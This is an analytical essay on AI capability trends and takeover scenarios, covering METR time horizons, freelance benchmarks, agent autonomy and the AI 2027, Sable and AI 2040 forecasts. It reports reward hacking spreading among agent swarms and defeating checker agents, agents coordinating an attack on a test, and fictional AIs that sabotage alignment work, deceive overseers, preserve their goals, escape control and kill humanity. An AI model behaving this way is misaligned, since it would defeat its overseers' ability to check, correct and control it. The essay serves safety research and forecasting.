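Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 67% for a two-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 33% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 50% horizon is four hours.

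A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's human testers start without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would, so a job that takes them two hours might take someone familiar with the code much less. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still counts as one-hour work, because a thousand people could each solve one.

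### From minutes to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The last line below comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
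| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 got halfway to the central guess within weeks. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. These two figures fit the earlier data reasonably well, since doubling at that rate from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 gives about 37 hours ten months later.

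Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the set of tasks:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt, long-run rate | About 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 up to August | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
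| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Faisal, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first three estimates come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought it possible that much more training by trial and error would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress instead sped up by about 50%, without a very large jump. This supports the view that abilities can grow quickly but continuously.

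Some of the later acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. For largely the same models, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on METR's old set of tasks and every 89 days on the new one. The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that raises that share from 1% to 10% gets ten times as much of this training from the same budget, but a company already at 50% can at most double the amount. The slowdown had not begun by November if horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months then.

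### Running out of tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed just five of them under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the others.

Human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages times, although failure suggests that a task is harder than the successful times imply. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because changing all the horizons by the same proportion leaves their growth rate unchanged. The trend could still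 be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The reanalysis could not test for this.

Increasing task length by the same factor also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI systems by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of that gain was easy to make. The later rise from one hour to twelve was in a range where difficulty grows more steadily with length, and Fithian's result is not a reason to discount it.

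### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can score the results. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that required judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

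Companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do real research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November data, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length.

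The gap Naam found between benchmark estimates and real work is even wider with the longest estimate for 1 September, which put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about twelve and nine minutes.

The gap looks smaller at 50% success. If agents finish 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to finish 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a tenfold gap at 50% is large, and a company that planned its staffing from METR's benchmark would overestimate how much work agents could do.

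*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a customer would accept the work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work, and human judges decide whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

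The best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in October 2025. Many attempts produced damaged or incomplete files, or work that looked amateurish. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were only a few months old. GPT-6 Astra could do software tasks of about a week, yet it failed almost four-fifths of the freelance projects, most of which were much shorter. From its freelance results alone, AI would have seemed almost useless in late 2025 and a serious competitor to freelancers a year later.

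### How much freedom do people give agents?

An agent's ability sets an upper limit on how much it can do alone, but its user may allow it much less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that in actual use Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished or stopped for its user. Only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, though that 45-minute threshold had nearly doubled in three months. It rose smoothly through the release of new models, which suggests that people were gradually trusting the agent with more and that it could already do more than they allowed.

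New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it offers less protection against one that can do serious damage in seconds or that hides what it is doing.

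By September 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts running time, regardless of what the agents achieve. An agent that spends a day on failed experiments raises it as much as one that spends a day making discoveries. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, however, describes the figure as agents doing three days' work for each human day.

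OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model, so they remain in charge of the overall direction. But as agents take on more of the work, people will know less about how it was done. Human review had already become less common at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

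### Ability, permission and unassigned goals

"Autonomy" can mean the ability to act alone, permission to do so, or the pursuit of goals that nobody assigned. A system can have any of these without the others, but scenarios often treat them as a single property.

| Case | Can it act alone? | May it? | Does it pursue unassigned goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | It can plan | No, a person carries out the plan | No |
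| Bostrom's superintelligence | Yes | No, until it escapes or persuades someone | Yes |
| Alex, in Cotra's 2022 scenario | Yes | Yes, after deployment | Probably, as a result of training |
| AI in Kulveit and colleagues' account | Yes | Yes | It need not |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Yes, for days | Only inside the test | Mostly not |

Time horizons and the Remote Labor Index measure only ability on tasks that people set. The length of a model's horizon doesn't show whether it has goals of its own or whether those goals are bad. Longer horizons make unassigned goals more dangerous, though, because most ways of gaining power take many steps. If any failure exposes a secret ten-step plan, the plan has about a 0.1% chance of working when each step has a 50% chance of success, and about a 60% chance when each step has a 95% chance. Reliability therefore matters more for a system that is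 plotting than for one that can try again openly, and current agents are weakest at working reliably on messy tasks.

The main dispute is whether AI systems develop goals as they become more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Branwen raised the similar possibility that a tool's internal planning might settle on gaining resources or control. OpenAI's July incident only partly supports this view, because the agents were mostly pursuing a test score, which is weaker than a lasting goal of their own that carries over between tasks.

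Permission is the easiest of the three to change. A company can quickly withdraw an agent's access, but it can't easily remove an ability or find out a model's goals. But if competitors gain from giving their agents more freedom, as Branwen expected, restrictions that only one company adopts may not last.

### Many agents instead of one

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios have one AI with one set of goals, so everything it controls works together. Companies now run large numbers of agents at once, sometimes built on different models, and these agents might not act as one. Safety plans often rely on agents not acting together, for example by having one agent check another.

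*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

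This matters for any safeguard that assumes agents behave independently. Suppose one agent does a job and another checks it, and each cheats 2% of the time. If they behave independently, both cheat in one job out of 2,500. But if the checker cheats 44% of the time after seeing the first agent cheat, both cheat in about one job out of 114. This example applies Vaid's network figures to a simpler arrangement, but it shows how much of the benefit of a second agent can be lost. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem, because each rarely cheats alone.

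Bad behaviour can thus spread through a group of agents without a central mind, a shared long-term goal or any agreement to conspire. In this respect, the group can resemble the unified system of the early scenarios. A takeover would be much harder than copying a shortcut, because the agents would have to divide up the work, keep it secret and stay loyal to a common aim. OpenAI's July incident involved some coordination of this kind, but some agents refused to join the attack. If dissenters report what they see, people have more chances to discover a group's plot than a single AI's.

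## What do the scenarios written since 2025 assume?

Three prominent scenarios published since 2025 start from AI as it is built now, by companies that already have customers and train large neural networks in expensive data centres. In *AI 2027*, progress is visible for several years, and then the strongest systems spend about a year improving their successors inside one company. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI called Sable, trouble starts with one night of unusually heavy computing. *AI 2040* describes how governments could spread the same transition over a decade.

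### AI 2027: public products, then a takeoff inside one company

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, and they started over many times. For the period up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain sells the public agents that are unreliable at first, but it trains its models mainly to help with AI research.

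In the scenario AI 2027, the safety team at a fictional company called OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release the model. Keeping it internal also suits the company, which wants to use it for its own research.

| Date in the story | System | Who can use it | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
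|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | OpenBrain, then the public | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | OpenBrain and a few officials, until China steals it in February | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | OpenBrain; the public gets a smaller version in July | 4 times, rising to 10 by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | OpenBrain | About 50 times |

These speeds apply to algorithms, not to the growth of computing power, so a fourfold speed-up makes AI improve only about twice as fast overall. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better than any human at AI research and thinking about 50 times as fast. Algorithms improve only 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the copies have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

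In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. AI 2027 estimates each interval by starting with how long people alone would need and then allowing for AI's help. At 50 times the normal speed, for example, ten years of human research takes about ten weeks. The scenario treats events from 2027 onward as much less certain than earlier ones. It estimates that the progress in that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take ten weeks or five years.

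Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses the main objection to its fast takeoff in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of chips to slow AI research, and factories and regulations to slow AI's effects on the economy. If both expectations are right, takeoff lasts decades. Alexander replies that better researchers get more out of the same chips, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. However, companies were also adding chips throughout that period.

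In the story, factories and regulations delay the economic effects for only a few months. During 2028, AI systems direct construction workers through their phones, governments waive rules in special zones, and the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. But people probably had their last chance to keep control in December 2027. Rapid economic growth therefore comes too late to serve as a warning, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that it might.

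### Why Agent-4 doesn't escape

OpenBrain restricts its data centres' internet connections, mainly to prevent theft. After China steals Agent-2, the company closes so many fast connections that copying Agent-3's parameters, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. It still gives copies of Agent-3 internet access for some of their training.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas. It never tries to escape. It already runs much of the company's daily work, including cybersecurity, and if it seems trustworthy, it will get more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. AI 2027 argues that Agent-4 would lose more than it gained by escaping, because someone would eventually notice, but also gives reasons why this might be wrong. Agent-4 might be unable to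 pass its goals on to a successor, a company in a race might do little after catching it, and copies outside the data centre could act without human approval.

The danger in *AI 2027* therefore comes mostly from delegation. As in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people hand over decisions because AI makes them well, but in *AI 2027* the AI is deceiving them and the handover takes months.

### Two endings, four months apart

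In AI 2027, OpenBrain's older models find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage them. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would have caught this. A whistleblower leaks a memo about the finding, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. China's leading project is two months behind.

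In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. The American and Chinese AI systems encourage an arms race, then negotiate a peace that secretly serves their own goals. Their joint successor could take over earlier but waits until it is certain of winning. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

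In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with a weaker model that reasons in English that they can read. The new model makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The government combines the leading American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The researchers learn to align later models, and humanity survives, although a small committee controls the AI.

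*AI 2027* dates superintelligence to December 2027 in its "race" ending and April 2028 in its "slowdown" ending, so even the slowdown is extremely fast by ordinary standards. The outcomes differ because, in the slowdown, researchers solve alignment within a few months once they can read a model's reasoning. This is probably the scenario's most optimistic assumption. *AI 2027* describes the slowdown ending as harder to write and doesn't recommend its strategy.

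### Sable: a takeover that doesn't start with an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They don't expect the details to come true and present the story as one of many routes to the same ending. Galvanic, a fictional company, trains Sable, a neural network that has a long-term memory, reasons in a form people can't read and performs better the more chips it runs on. One night, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematical problems. With that much computing power, Sable realises that its aims differ from Galvanic's and finds a way to preserve its own through its next round of training.

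Galvanic then supplies Sable to other businesses. Sable gets a copy of its parameters onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control, obtains money and recruits human helpers. At first it avoids building a more intelligent successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its aims. Instead it spreads an engineered disease that causes cancer. People give AI more chips, laboratories and robots to find treatments. Sable eventually becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

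In the story, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, a single AI with one set of aims becomes dangerous before anyone has seen a weaker version do anything similar, escapes its developer's control, and uses biology and human helpers to gain power. But Sable comes from a large company with customers, needs enormous computing power, and exploits people's dependence on AI. The takeover also begins without recursive self-improvement, so doubts about a software intelligence explosion are not enough to dismiss the story.

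The Sable story depends more heavily on people failing to notice what the AI is thinking. Investigators could reconstruct OpenAI's July 2026 incident because the agents had left a written record of their plans. Both *AI 2027* and the Sable story assume that companies will build a model that reasons in a form people can't read, which would remove that protection. The two stories differ on whether a misaligned AI would gain more by escaping or by staying where people trust it.

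### AI 2040: a gradual takeoff by agreement

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", its second long scenario after *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In it, companies could build superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, of the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

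Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. Under the plan, countries reach an agreement in 2029 and share research data so that each can check the others' work. They limit AI to the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then keep a formal pause until 2040 while researchers work on alignment, and build superintelligence after that. The plan therefore assumes that inspectors can tell when a system is close to the limit and that no important developer can secretly exceed it.

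In *AI 2040*, governments choose the takeoff speed, which earlier writers mostly treated as something to predict. Governments limit what AI can do, but people keep finding uses for the AI they have, so the economic effects arrive well before superintelligence. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast episode with Kokotajlo, economic growth is still "roughly doubling every year", and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. If the growth quote means that output doubles every year, the economy grows 32-fold in five years.

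Kulveit and colleagues would expect most people to lose their influence in a world where so few work. The plan is meant to prevent this by spreading the technology's power widely during the delay. Pacing AI gives people more time to arrange this, but doesn't by itself spread that power.

### How the authors of AI 2027 checked their forecast

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. These estimates are compatible because someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60% chance that AGI will come later. Readers could easily miss this distinction, and the authors later explained it more prominently.

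AI Futures Project first moved its forecast for coding later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events. They found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

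A critic writing in Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Test scores and data-centre construction had kept the average up. AI companies' revenue had been at 80% of the predicted level, but a reply to the critic noted that it had since exceeded the prediction. The criticism still mattered because the scenario's events in 2027 depend mainly on how much AI speeds up research.

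During 2026, the authors' forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder" moved earlier again. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

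*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change in April mainly to time horizons growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced a method for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, based on how much faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If engineers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's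 staff had estimated in a survey, the same calculation gives September 2027. The forecast depends heavily on self-reported speedups that may be too high.

### Five months ahead of the scenario

The largest change came in November, after METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large acceleration by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

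All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates for the superhuman AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match the new 1.7 figure. The date moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. These methods are not independent, because several use Anthropic's data and the METR report was the biggest influence on the forecast.

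METR's uncertainty therefore greatly affects the comparison with the scenario. If progress is twice as fast as before and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, AI multiplies it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. But METR said an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. If AI still accounted for 80% of the speedup, it would multiply progress by about 1.2 or 2.1. At the lower figure, there would be little reason to think reality was ahead of the scenario.

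The authors looked for mistakes in their model and reached no firm conclusion. The model may well have been wrong to give the event less than a 4% chance, but the estimate that seems to contradict it could also be too high. In February, AI's effect on research was further behind its predicted level than anything else in the forecast, but by November it was ahead. AI probably did become much more useful in between, but such a large change also shows how hard this effect is to measure.

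The condition that nobody slows down matters because the forecasters are urging companies to pause across the industry, and want an international agreement to follow. Their new forecast is ahead of the schedule in *AI 2040*, where countries don't reach an agreement until 2029.

### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Christiano's November forecast attracted attention because he had made the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies take no precautions that would slow them down.

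Christiano's main reason is the growing automation of AI research. He thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point during a fast intelligence explosion, and that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting them control a superintelligence. Slowing down partway through would also be difficult. AI companies' security is too weak, so if a company delayed a powerful model, someone might steal it or the methods for building it. He therefore wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.

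Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Much of the new forecast follows from Christiano's 2018 argument, in which AI doubles the speed of progress, doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. If AI had nearly completed the first doubling by late 2026, progress would be four times as fast by about spring 2027 and eight times as fast by summer. On that schedule, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 is not surprising.

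The economy fits his earlier view less well. Companies have sold weaker systems for years, as he expected, but those systems have not produced the economic boom he expected. Superintelligence in 2027 would therefore almost certainly mean a sudden takeoff by his definition.

He had never ruled that out, and had once put its probability at 40–50%. He also thought the speed of takeoff would still be uncertain when AI revenue was in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue is still in that range. His forecast is therefore more a change in dates than a reversal, but it undermines the hope that a visible economic boom would give people years to prepare.

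### Doubts about 2027

Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about these forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thinks that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate enough to remove weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data.

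Erdil doubts that software could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and almost no new data from the real world. He considers the evidence for this insufficient, which is reasonable given how uncertain the estimates of *r* are. He still expects AI to improve, and thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

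The gap between them is smaller than it looks, because a 20% chance is odds of one to four. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would therefore bring Erdil to 50%, and a clear second acceleration at several companies might be enough. They also agree that the situation requires a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

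Mowshowitz also expects very fast progress but worries that some people have overreacted to METR's report and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. When progress is exponential, small changes in the rate of acceleration can change such dates a lot, as the revisions to *AI 2027* have shown. But he thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance.

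He concludes that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later. *AI 2040* suits a later takeoff better than an early one. An emergency pause would help with an early takeoff, but if the danger took years to arrive, governments and companies would need to be able to extend the pause or replace it with something more durable.
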